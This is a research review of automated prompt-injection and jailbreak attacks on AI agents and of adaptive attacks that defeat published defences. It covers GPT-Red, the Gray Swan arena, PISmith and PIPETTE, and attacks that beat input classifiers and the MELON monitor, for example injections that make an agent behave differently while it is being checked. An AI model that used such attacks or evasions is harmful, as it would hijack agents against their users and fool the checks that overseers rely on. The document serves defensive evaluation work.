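OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to target the actions of the Atlas browser agent, which clicks and types on the user's behalf. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can send drafts to a simulator, which runs the agent on each draft and returns its reasoning and actions. This output shows where the agent stopped following the planted instruction, which a yes-or-no result would not reveal.

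The attacker found injections that made the agent carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. In one example, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI also reports strategies that its human testers had not found, but gives no success rates. The developer's search has an advantage over real attackers because it can use the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

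### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extended this kind of training from one product to many environments. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which it learns at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded for causing a valid failure, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing the task earns them no reward. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones.

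Each environment has its own threat model, so GPT-Red might control part of a local file, a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. An attacker trained on one product can memorize what works through a single channel, whereas GPT-Red had to learn to work within each environment's limits. It needs the same skill in an unfamiliar environment.

By the end of training, the attacker could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which now fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. That rate was measured against the same attacker GPT-5.6 was trained on.

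The main test of transfer used a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red wrote new attacks for each scenario, so this is trained-attacker transfer. The result is strong evidence that the training carried over to new scenarios, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to other companies' models, because OpenAI made both GPT-Red and GPT-5.1.

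### The terms of the human comparison

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000. The attackers saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to cause. They filled in one marked space in an email, file or web page, and the agent then had one turn to respond, with as many tool calls as it needed.

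GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves. Participants could switch freely between anonymised models and scenarios, so nobody had to attack every scenario or spend equal effort on each. GPT-Red probably tried every scenario, in which case its test would have had no such gaps in coverage. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts by GPT-Red or the participants.

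In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack had to cause the harmful action and also make the agent's final answer hide what had happened. Depending on the model, only about a quarter to a half of the attacks that caused the action also met the second condition. If OpenAI's copy left out that condition, GPT-Red had a much easier task. There was a similar mismatch in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Contestants in its human contest also had to get the agent to complete the user's task, while the automated attacks of Nasr and colleagues did not have to.

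The 13% human success rate doesn't match either of the contest's measures. People succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. They broke the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, in 35.1% of scenarios, so they must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share. The 13% may be an average over individual attackers or over a sample of their attempts. If the whole group's success rate was closer to 35%, GPT-Red's was still about twice as high, rather than six times.

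Most models in the contest, including GPT-5.1, also ran with their reasoning mode off and without external filters. In a later test, 30% of previously successful attacks worked against Kimi K2 with reasoning on, and 35% worked with it off. The contest now recurs, with rounds through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so researchers could compare people and an automated attacker more fairly by giving both the same new scenarios and number of attempts.

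### Finished injections in the arena

The contest also provides good data on how attacks transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 contest models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates between 44% and 81% on the other models. But attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

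A developer who collects old injections from weak models would therefore learn almost nothing about a strong one. Attacks found on a strong model are a useful first test for others, though these transfer rates may be too high because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Some of the attacks had, in effect, already been selected for transfer.

One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the most successful strategies differed by type of agent, and only one was in the top three for all of tool use, coding and operating a computer. An attacker trained on one type of agent may therefore focus on the wrong strategies for another, which is a good reason to train on many types.

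Automated attackers and people can also find the same kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues credit an early version of GPT-Red with discovering "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which plant false reasoning for the target to accept as its own. These succeeded more than 95% of the time as direct injections against GPT-5.1. People in the arena also used fake reasoning in indirect injections, where it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified.

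### The vending machine and the coding agent

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and access to a close simulation, where it could try attacks and see the agent's tool calls. It then used the finished attack on the real agent and achieved all three goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

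This test combines two kinds of transfer. GPT-Red's success in the simulation was trained-attacker transfer, since it had to find an attack on an unfamiliar system. The move from the simulation to the machine was prompt transfer between near-copies, the easiest kind. An outsider without a faithful simulation would have to experiment on the live agent, where failed attempts might attract attention. The test also covered only one system and had no other attacker for comparison.

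In the third test, GPT-Red tried to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, leak private data in ten new scenarios, with Codex running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, which had instructions to attack but no special training. GPT-Red attacked Codex directly, so the result doesn't depend on prompt transfer. This test also has the most useful baseline of the three, because a company without GPT-Red could use an ordinary strong model in the same way. With only ten scenarios, though, a small difference in successes could be luck.

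A specially trained attacker built on a weak model can do worse than a general one built on a strong model. In *AdvSim2Real* (2026), a web agent in a simulated web completed 75% of its tasks without an attack and 48% against attackers trained in that setting. It completed only 23% against Kimi-K3, a large general model that took no part in the training. Kimi-K3 tried an injection in at least 95% of runs, while the trained attackers did so in 67% to 81%, which explains part of the gap.

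### Conversations and images

*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation and at attacks that use images, and that human testers still catch things it misses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports the same limits, but neither source gives figures.

The arena allows the attacker only one message, so testing there would not have revealed the first weakness. The 84% is therefore little evidence about an attacker who can reply to the agent, for example in an email thread. The second weakness matters for browsing agents, which often work from screenshots. These channels still need a separate attacker, even with training on many environments.

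### Jailbreak conversations with tools added

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) takes three attacks that unfold over a conversation with a chatbot and moves them to a setting where the target can call tools. Crescendo starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. ActorAttack builds its questions around people or roles connected to the harmful topic. X-Teaming plans a conversation, then revises both the plan and the wording. All three are jailbreaks, so the user is still the attacker.

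The target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and the test set had 200 harmful requests. The last two columns show how many requests changed from failure to success, or the reverse, when the target had tools:

| Attack | Without tools | With tools | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 91.0% | 78.0% | 11 | 37 |
| ActorAttack | 51.0% | 56.0% | 42 | 32 |
| X-Teaming | 76.0% | 55.5% | 23 | 64 |

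Dou and Yang think that tool calls interrupt the slow build-up that Crescendo and X-Teaming depend on, and fill the conversation with unrelated output. ActorAttack does more of the attack at the start. Its improvement could easily be chance, since 42 gains against 32 losses is close to an even split, but the other two attacks clearly got worse.

The net figures leave out most of the changes in individual outcomes. ActorAttack's success rate changed by only five points, but the outcome changed for 74 of the 200 requests. A team that tested only the chatbot version would get the total roughly right but would be wrong about which requests succeed. It is uncertain how much of this change comes from the tools, because some outcomes would probably change if the same attack were run twice.

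The AJAR harness also raised X-Teaming's success rate without tools from 65% to 76%, because it can remove a refused message from the conversation and try again from an earlier point. Of the 47 requests on which only the AJAR version succeeded, 36 involved at least one such retry. An attacker who plants text in someone else's inbox can't undo a failed attempt this way, as a tester can with a simulated agent.

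### A search method from games

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, ran Go-Explore on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini with 12 tools. Go-Explore is a search method from reinforcement learning research, where it helped with games that seldom give a reward. It saves the situations it has reached, returns to one that it has rarely visited and explores from there. The injected instructions stayed fixed in a few files, and the search varied the requests that led the agent to them.

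The outcome depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Bhatt and colleagues ran two versions of the search with five seeds each. The two versions averaged 1.8 and 4.6 alerts per run, but single runs ranged from 0 to 16. The researchers call this an eightfold spread, which is imprecise because the lowest count was zero, so the ratio of highest to lowest is undefined. The run with 16 alerts had about 3.5 times the average for its version.

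The alerts are also a poor measure of success, because between 70% and 90% were false alarms, in which the agent did something suspicious that no injection had caused. Three of the experiments produced only 13 verified attacks in total.

The variation between seeds undermines some of the study's other conclusions. Bhatt and colleagues report that extra rewards for promising behaviour ruined the search, because alerts fell from 16 to 1. But they compared only one run of each kind, and the run without extra rewards was the best of five such runs. The other four averaged 1.75 alerts, so a result of 1 isn't surprising even if the extra rewards had no effect. A team that runs a search method only once on a new target can't tell whether a poor result is due to the method or the seed.

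Reinforcement learning has its own version of this problem. PISmith, a tool that trains a model to write injections, generates a group of candidates for each task and gives each one the advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. With two successes among eight candidates, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the attacker learns to write more like the successes. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the attacker learns nothing. *RAISED* (2026) reports that this happened when PISmith attacked newly hardened agents. On most of them, its reward stayed at zero throughout, and the paper rightly declines to count this as evidence of robustness.

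### Many attacks, few techniques

The same formula rewards repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, training makes that trick more likely on every later task. The attacker can then produce thousands of successful injections that all exploit one weakness. Bhatt and colleagues saw similar repetition without training. In their search, 20 agents working in parallel found four types of attack, and 100 agents found many more attacks but no new types.

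He and colleagues tested what this does to a defence. They ran PISmith and an older tool, RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks, collected every successful injection and trained agents to resist them. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. He and colleagues then attacked the trained agents with three methods that had played no part in the training. These are the numbers of test tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three hijacked the agent:

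| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of safe runs | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe runs | 6 | 8 |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave a weaker defence than training on the smaller collection in three of the four comparisons. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, Zorz (2026) writes that training on more attacks leaves agents easier to hijack. The comparison is with agents trained on the smaller collection, not with agents given no training.

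The evidence for even this narrower claim is thin. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783), so those comparisons are a poor test of whether quantity matters. On Qwen, the smaller collection did better by eight tasks in one comparison, and the larger did better by one task in the other. Zorz adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

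He and colleagues suspect that near-duplicates are the cause. To test this, they had a language model describe how each injection works, reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques and measured how well that list explained a set of unseen attacks. For both tools, the score stopped rising early in the search, even as the number of injections grew. This supports the idea that later injections add little, but it doesn't explain why PISmith's collection did worse than RL-Hammer's, because both had the same problem.

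Both tools already had safeguards against repetition, but these compared wording, and an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, instead adds the reward

s × (1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the share of the attack that known techniques explain. A successful attack that is 90% familiar earns 0.1, and a completely new one earns 1. The resulting collection explained the unseen attacks much better, with scores of about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama, compared with 0.20 and 0.35 for RL-Hammer. Agents trained with PIPETTE gave in to attackers that kept rewriting their injections on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. PIPETTE also changes how the agents learn, however, so more varied attacks may deserve only part of the credit.

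Other studies give mixed evidence on how much variety a defence needs. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding injections built on two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack against an agent from 25.7% to 30.7%. In *ToolHazard* (2026), training on three techniques lowered the attack success rate from 37.2% to 26.9%, and training on all six lowered it to 25.5%. Three techniques therefore gave almost 90% of the benefit of six. However, the number of techniques doesn't measure how different they are, and the three left out may have resembled the three included.

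Varying the injection's location and goal also matters. *AutoPI* reports that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, the training made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) notes that a search for better wording tests only the goals the tester chose. An agent that never sends money to a stranger may still change one important fact in an otherwise correct summary, but a harness that checks only for the payment would record the attack as a failure.

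## The properties of a target that decide whether a general method works

GCG hid most vulnerabilities from several code scanners, but on a code agent's execution tasks it did no better than plain requests. PAIR jailbroke chatbots within a few dozen queries but mostly failed on robots. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make such reversals unavoidable. It proves that no search method beats any other on average, but it assumes that all possible objective functions are equally likely, which isn't true of real targets.

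### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function f that gives each input a score. A search method chooses each new input using only the inputs it has already tried and their scores, and it never tries the same input twice. For any two methods a₁ and a₂ and any number of queries m,

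Σ P(s | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(s | f, m, a₂),

where s is a particular sequence of m scores and each sum runs over every possible f. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both methods. This holds even if one of them picks inputs at random or deliberately moves towards worse scores.

Suppose there are four inputs, each scoring 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible functions. A method tries two inputs and both score 1. Four of the 16 functions fit these results, and each untested input scores 1 in exactly two of those four, so the results give no reason to try one before the other.

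Real targets are more predictable than most of the functions in the sum. A chatbot usually responds in similar ways to similar requests, whereas in most of those functions, changing one letter would produce an unrelated score. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when the no-free-lunch result still holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems. The set must be closed under permutation, which means that shuffling which inputs get which scores in any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set. A limit on how sharply scores can change between neighbouring inputs breaks this condition, because shuffling can put very different scores side by side.

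The theorem therefore allows one method to do well on every target anyone would want to attack, but it doesn't provide one. Wolpert and Macready point out that structure alone is no reason to prefer a particular method. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the search.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that different problems share a lot of structure, because real data tend to follow simple patterns. For example, networks designed for images could also learn from tables about airline delays and advertising clicks when the tables were reshaped into pictures. This is only indirect evidence about attacks, because it concerns learning from labelled data, while attackers look for the unusual inputs on which a model departs from its normal behaviour.

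Whether a method transfers to a new target depends on which of its assumptions still hold there. For example, a language model that writes attacks has learned a lot about how people phrase requests and how chatbots refuse them. Much of this knowledge also applies to speech assistants, but little of it helps with a robot's movements.

### How much each query reveals

Suppose an attack has ten positions with 100 options each, and only one combination works. If the harness scores each position separately, the attacker can solve them one at a time in at most 10 × 100 = 1,000 trials. If the harness reports only complete success, the attacker may have to try all 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about three billion years at 1,000 trials per second.

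The number of working combinations matters as well. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of trials, over all problems with n working inputs out of a total of |X|, as

(|X| + 1) / (n + 1).

A blind search needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ tries if only one combination works. If one in every 1,000 works, it needs about 1,000, which is roughly as good as a search that gets a score for each position. Guidance therefore matters most when successes are rare, and Best-of-N can succeed without it on requests where they are fairly common.

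Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that attacks need fewer queries when the target reveals more. They attacked seven models to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak them or recover text the models had been trained to forget. When the attacker saw only the answer, the attacker needed about 1,000 queries to succeed. Adding the probabilities behind the answer reduced this to about 100, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen.

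Their theory measures the information I, in bits, that each response gives about the property the attacker wants to learn. To reach an error rate of ε, the attacker needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 664 queries at 0.01 bits each, or 66 at 0.1 bits. The bound fits the extraction of hidden text better than it fits jailbreaks, where the attacker has to find an input that works as well as learn about the target. In the experiments, though, jailbreaks followed the same pattern. When the attacks were GCG and PAIR, doubling the information roughly halved the number of queries. Simple paraphrasing, which doesn't use the responses to choose its next attempt, showed no such relationship. Extra feedback helps only if the search method can use it.

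A yes-or-no answer can still be informative. 67 questions could identify one combination among 10²⁰ if each answer ruled out half of those remaining. Learning only whether an attempt completely succeeded is much less helpful, because almost every answer is "no" and rules out just one combination. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, defeated GPT-5's input filter and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with an automated search whose only feedback was whether the filter had flagged each query.

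Guided search also needs the candidates close to a good one to be good themselves. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) describes a condition under which searching near earlier candidates beats blind search. When Hughes and colleagues made small changes to successful speech attacks, the attacks usually got worse, so a graded score would probably have helped them less than the ten-position example suggests.

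### Attacks that correspond to no real input

A malware detector usually represents a program as a list of numbers called features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real objects, such as programs, the problem space. A gradient attack can find a feature list that the detector accepts, but there may be no program with those features.

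*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from botnet detection, where the detector looks for network traffic from hijacked computers. Its features include the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. If the traffic has 1,000 bytes over 10 connections, the bytes per connection must be 100. An attack that changes only this last feature to 80 produces values that no real traffic could have, since 10 × 80 isn't 1,000.

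Even when a suitable program exists, the attacker may have no way to work back from the features to the program. Changes to a program also have side effects. Adding one function call may require new parameters and imported files, which alter other features. If x is the original feature list and δ is the change the attacker wants, the modified program has the features

x + δ + η,

where η represents the side effects. These may help or hurt the attack, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance.

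Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that any attack on real objects should specify. They developed the list for malware, but it also applies to a prompt injection:

| Constraint | Android malware | Injection in an email |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker adds code but removes none | The attacker writes the email but can't change the user's request |
| Preserved behaviour | The malicious function still works | The text still asks for the attacker's action |
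| Plausibility | The app looks like a real app | The email looks ordinary to a person |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The added code survives the removal of unused code | The text survives filtering and reformatting |

They prove that an attack on a real object can exist only if there is also an attack on its features. The reverse holds if the attacker can change every feature by any permitted amount while meeting all four constraints. Digital images come close to satisfying this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Programs do not come close to satisfying it, so a method that works well on pixels can fail on code.

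Specialised attacks can overcome these limits. Pierazzi and colleagues evaded an Android malware detector and a hardened version of it by adding pieces of harmless apps to malicious ones. The attack worked whenever their editing tool didn't crash, and most edits took less than 100 seconds. They had to change more features to evade the hardened detector, but this didn't protect it, because one piece of added code can change many features at once.

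Constraints don't always make a general method useless, however. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained detectors on examples from unrestricted attacks, then tested them against attacks that produce realistic inputs. The table shows how similar the two attacks' changes were in direction (1 means identical) and how often the detector was right under the realistic attack:

| Detector | Similarity | No extra training | Trained on unrestricted attack | Trained on realistic attack |
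|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, Neris data | 0.88 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 76% | 77% | 95% |

Training on unrestricted botnet examples worked perfectly, even though none of them described possible traffic. The unrestricted and restricted attacks both made their largest changes to the same feature. For malware, the two attacks had little in common, and training on the unrestricted one achieved almost nothing. Similarity between the attacks doesn't explain everything, since training helped much less on film reviews, where the attacks were about as similar as they were on botnet traffic.

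These experiments test training rather than attack transfer, but one check applies directly to attacks. A spelling corrector removed 87% of the successful text attacks that changed individual characters, and only 7% of those that replaced words with synonyms.

Some targets have constraints on their output. A robot plan, for example, must use only functions the robot has, and RoboPAIR's checker tests for this.

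### Meeting several conditions at once

An attack that has to pass a filter and produce harmful content can fail even when each part is easy on its own. Suppose half of the candidates pass the filter and half produce the content. If the two are independent, a quarter do both. If the filter catches exactly the candidates that produce the content, none do. A harness that reports only the separate rates can't distinguish these cases.

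How the scorer combines the conditions affects which candidates the search favours. Suppose one candidate scores 1.0 for passing the filter and 0 for harmful content, while another scores 0.4 for each. Adding the scores favours the first candidate, 1.0 to 0.8, although it is useless, while multiplying them favours the second, 0.16 to 0. But multiplication also gives zero to every candidate that completely fails one condition, so the search can't detect progress on the other.

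General jailbreak methods often score only one condition, such as whether the target refused. Removing refusals achieves little if the target seldom refuses and the task usually fails for other reasons, as the refusal ceiling for code agents shows. In the clearest test of an added condition, FLIRT's success rate against image generators fell sharply when its prompts also had to look harmless.

### Checking success automatically

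A scorer's mistakes accumulate during a long search. If it wrongly accepts one failure in 1,000, an attack that never works still has a 63% chance of at least one reported success in 1,000 independent tries. After 10,000 tries, the largest budget in the original Best-of-N tests, the chance is above 99.9%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how unreliable language-model judges can be. The researchers attacked four open models and had people label 6,642 answers that a version of the StrongReject scorer had flagged as harmful. People agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). On a balanced sample of these answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was hard because the sample left out the obvious refusals that judges handle easily.

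In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. The original Best-of-N results don't have this problem because Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand. The correction is rough because it multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, but a request with several flagged answers has several chances of a real success. The researchers recommend collecting more than one flagged answer per request.

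Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that optimised text can substantially raise a judge's scores. A search that relies on a judge may therefore end up fooling the judge instead of the target.

### Shared representations

A text attack can work in speech without a new search if the model represents spoken and typed sentences in much the same way, because the bound on unsafe answers then allows only a small difference between the two. Converting the text to speech must also preserve whatever the attack relies on, such as formatting.

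This is still mostly an argument, because similarity only partly predicted which attacks would transfer in the speech and image experiments.

Even with a shared representation of the input, a new kind of output, such as a robot's movements, still needs its own scorer.

### Steps between the input and the harm

An attack on an agent may have to influence several decisions in a row. If it succeeds at each of ten decisions with probability 0.8, it completes the sequence 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Raising each probability to 0.9 raises that rate to 35%. A test of one decision would show a gain of only ten percentage points, although the attack had become more than three times as likely to complete the sequence.

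The difficulty of attacking an agent depends on how many decisions the attacker has to influence. The total number of steps can be misleading, because an agent may do most of the work correctly once the attacker has changed its goal. Agents can also retry failed actions, so multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

Long sequences also reduce feedback, because a failure at the end doesn't show which decision went wrong. If the harness can score intermediate stages, such as opening the right file, the problem becomes more like solving the ten positions separately. But the attacker has to know which stages lead to the harm, and an agent may cause the harm by a route the scorer doesn't cover.

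### The cost of a query

The no-free-lunch theorem counts queries without accounting for the time or money each one takes. Suppose a chatbot takes two seconds to respond and an agent takes five minutes to finish a task. A harness that runs one attempt at a time can make 43,200 attempts a day on the chatbot but only 288 on the agent. GCG's usual 256,000 evaluations would take six days at the chatbot's speed and almost two and a half years at the agent's. Running attempts in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the amount of money spent.

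Valid inputs can also be slow to produce. In the tests by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a realistic text attack took about four or five times as long per example as an unrestricted one. For malware, it took more than 22,000 times as long (45 seconds against 0.002 seconds), because the harness had to run each modified program to check that it still worked.

Outside testers also risk having their accounts suspended. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful text often led to suspensions. A developer testing its own product can avoid this, so it may be able to run searches that an outsider can't.

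### Tests to run before reusing a harness

In the table below, "controlled" means researchers compared conditions while keeping most of the set-up fixed. "Argument" means the case rests mainly on reasoning about the mechanism, even if some earlier results agree with it.

| Property of the target | Part of the harness affected | Cheap test before reuse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative feedback | Scorer and selection of candidates | Score 50 candidates and a few small variations of each. Check that scores differ and that good candidates have good neighbours. | Controlled, by Kaneko and Baldwin |
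| Hard constraints on inputs | Proposal of candidates | Send 100 candidates through the real compiler, parser or delivery channel and count how many survive. | Controlled, by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but for training against attacks |
| Several conditions for success | Scorer | Record each condition separately for 100 candidates, including refusals, and count how many meet all of them. | Argument, plus one controlled test with FLIRT |
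| Automatic checking | Scorer | Label 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures by hand. | Controlled, in *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
| Shared representation | Connection to the target | Convert 20 working text attacks and ask the target to repeat what it received. Then compare its answers with those to the typed versions. | Argument, with mixed experimental results |
| Steps between input and harm | Scorer and budget | Start some runs halfway through a staged attack and see whether success rises. | Argument |
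| Cost of a query | Budget | Time 20 complete attempts, including resets, and calculate how many the budget allows. | Argument, with measured costs for producing valid inputs |

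## Fitting the attack to the defence, and what a failed attack shows

Tests like these can show that a harness works on a target, but people who design a defence usually know the standard attacks and build the defence to stop them. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of the defence it faces. Research on image classifiers first showed how much this adaptation matters.

### Image defences that hid their gradients

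Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine image defences from one leading conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. Slightly altered images could still fool these classifiers, but standard attacks could no longer find the right alterations.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the classifier sees the image. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, as it was with Chameleon's image tokens. If g is the rounding step and f is the loss, the attacker can run the image through both as usual but calculate the gradient as if the rounding did nothing:

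∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), where z = g(x).

The approximation works because a rounded image looks much like the original. Other defences resized or shifted each image at random, which made the gradient different on every query. The attacker gets around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues used repairs like these to break six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

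Many designers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences whose designers had done this, and broke all of them. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and the paper concludes that fitting an attack to a defence can't be automated.

### A standard set of attacks

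Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to spare researchers most of the work of fitting an attack to each defence. It combines three gradient attacks with a random search that needs only the classifier's outputs, and it sets step sizes automatically. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case it measured lower robustness than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

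A standard set of attacks was enough to expose those overestimates because the models were similar in the ways that affect the attacks. Under the conditions set by RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, a classifier should have usable gradients, give the same output each time for the same image, and not run a separate optimisation for each input. AutoAttack can badly overestimate the robustness of a defence that breaks these conditions, for the reasons Athalye and colleagues identified. The random search gives some warning of this, since the gradients are probably misleading if it succeeds where the gradient attacks fail.

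Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Nasr and colleagues note that automated text attacks are slow and expensive, need a lot of tuning, and often do worse than skilled human attackers. Researchers therefore tend to test a new defence with a fixed list of old prompts, or with a general method such as GCG on a small budget. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than that of image research a decade ago.

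### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign's designers, for example, had reported 2%, and the designers of Data Sentinel had found that it missed almost no attacks. The fixed attack in this table is a ready-made injection template from AgentDojo, a public test set for agents:

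| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | Search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | Search |
| RPO | Adds an optimised prompt against harmful answers | – | 98% | Reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
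| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | – | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 5% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI | Filters inputs | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | 26% | 94% | Search |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | 28% | 90% | Search |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a second model from repeating a secret key | – | Over 80% | Reinforcement learning |
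| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and compares the actions | 0% | 89% | Search |

The search results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a modified Llama model. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without a defence. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

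The tailoring was modest. For reinforcement learning, the attacking model received the methods section of the defence's paper, and the researchers chose a score to suit each defence. For StruQ, the score measured only how likely the target was to produce the attacker's phrase. For RPO and Circuit Breakers, it also included a classifier's rating of the answer. For Data Sentinel, it included how likely the detector was to repeat its secret key, so that the search would try to fool the target and the detector at once. An outsider would need their own copy of the detector to calculate that score.

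The evolutionary search used the same settings throughout, but for the filters it also received each filter's verdict and confidence. Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient attack only on RPO, where ordinary GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

They measured the effect of knowing how a defence works only for MELON. MELON runs the agent twice, and the second time it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction is assumed to have come from the data, and MELON flags it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some of its injections happened to work only in the first run. When the model writing the injections was given full details of MELON, it soon produced conditional injections that told the agent to behave differently when summarising,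 and the success rate rose to 95%. An agent has no reason to do the attacker's task without an injection, so the no-attack rate should be close to zero, and the general search therefore achieved about 76/95, or 0.80, of the adaptive attack's gain.

The results support a fairly optimistic view of method transfer. The same four-step loop worked against defences based on prompts, training, filters and secret checks once it had a suitable score and, in some cases, a description of the defence. But Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and didn't run every method on all 12 defences. Except for MELON, the results don't show how much of the success came from the loop and how much from fitting it to the defence.

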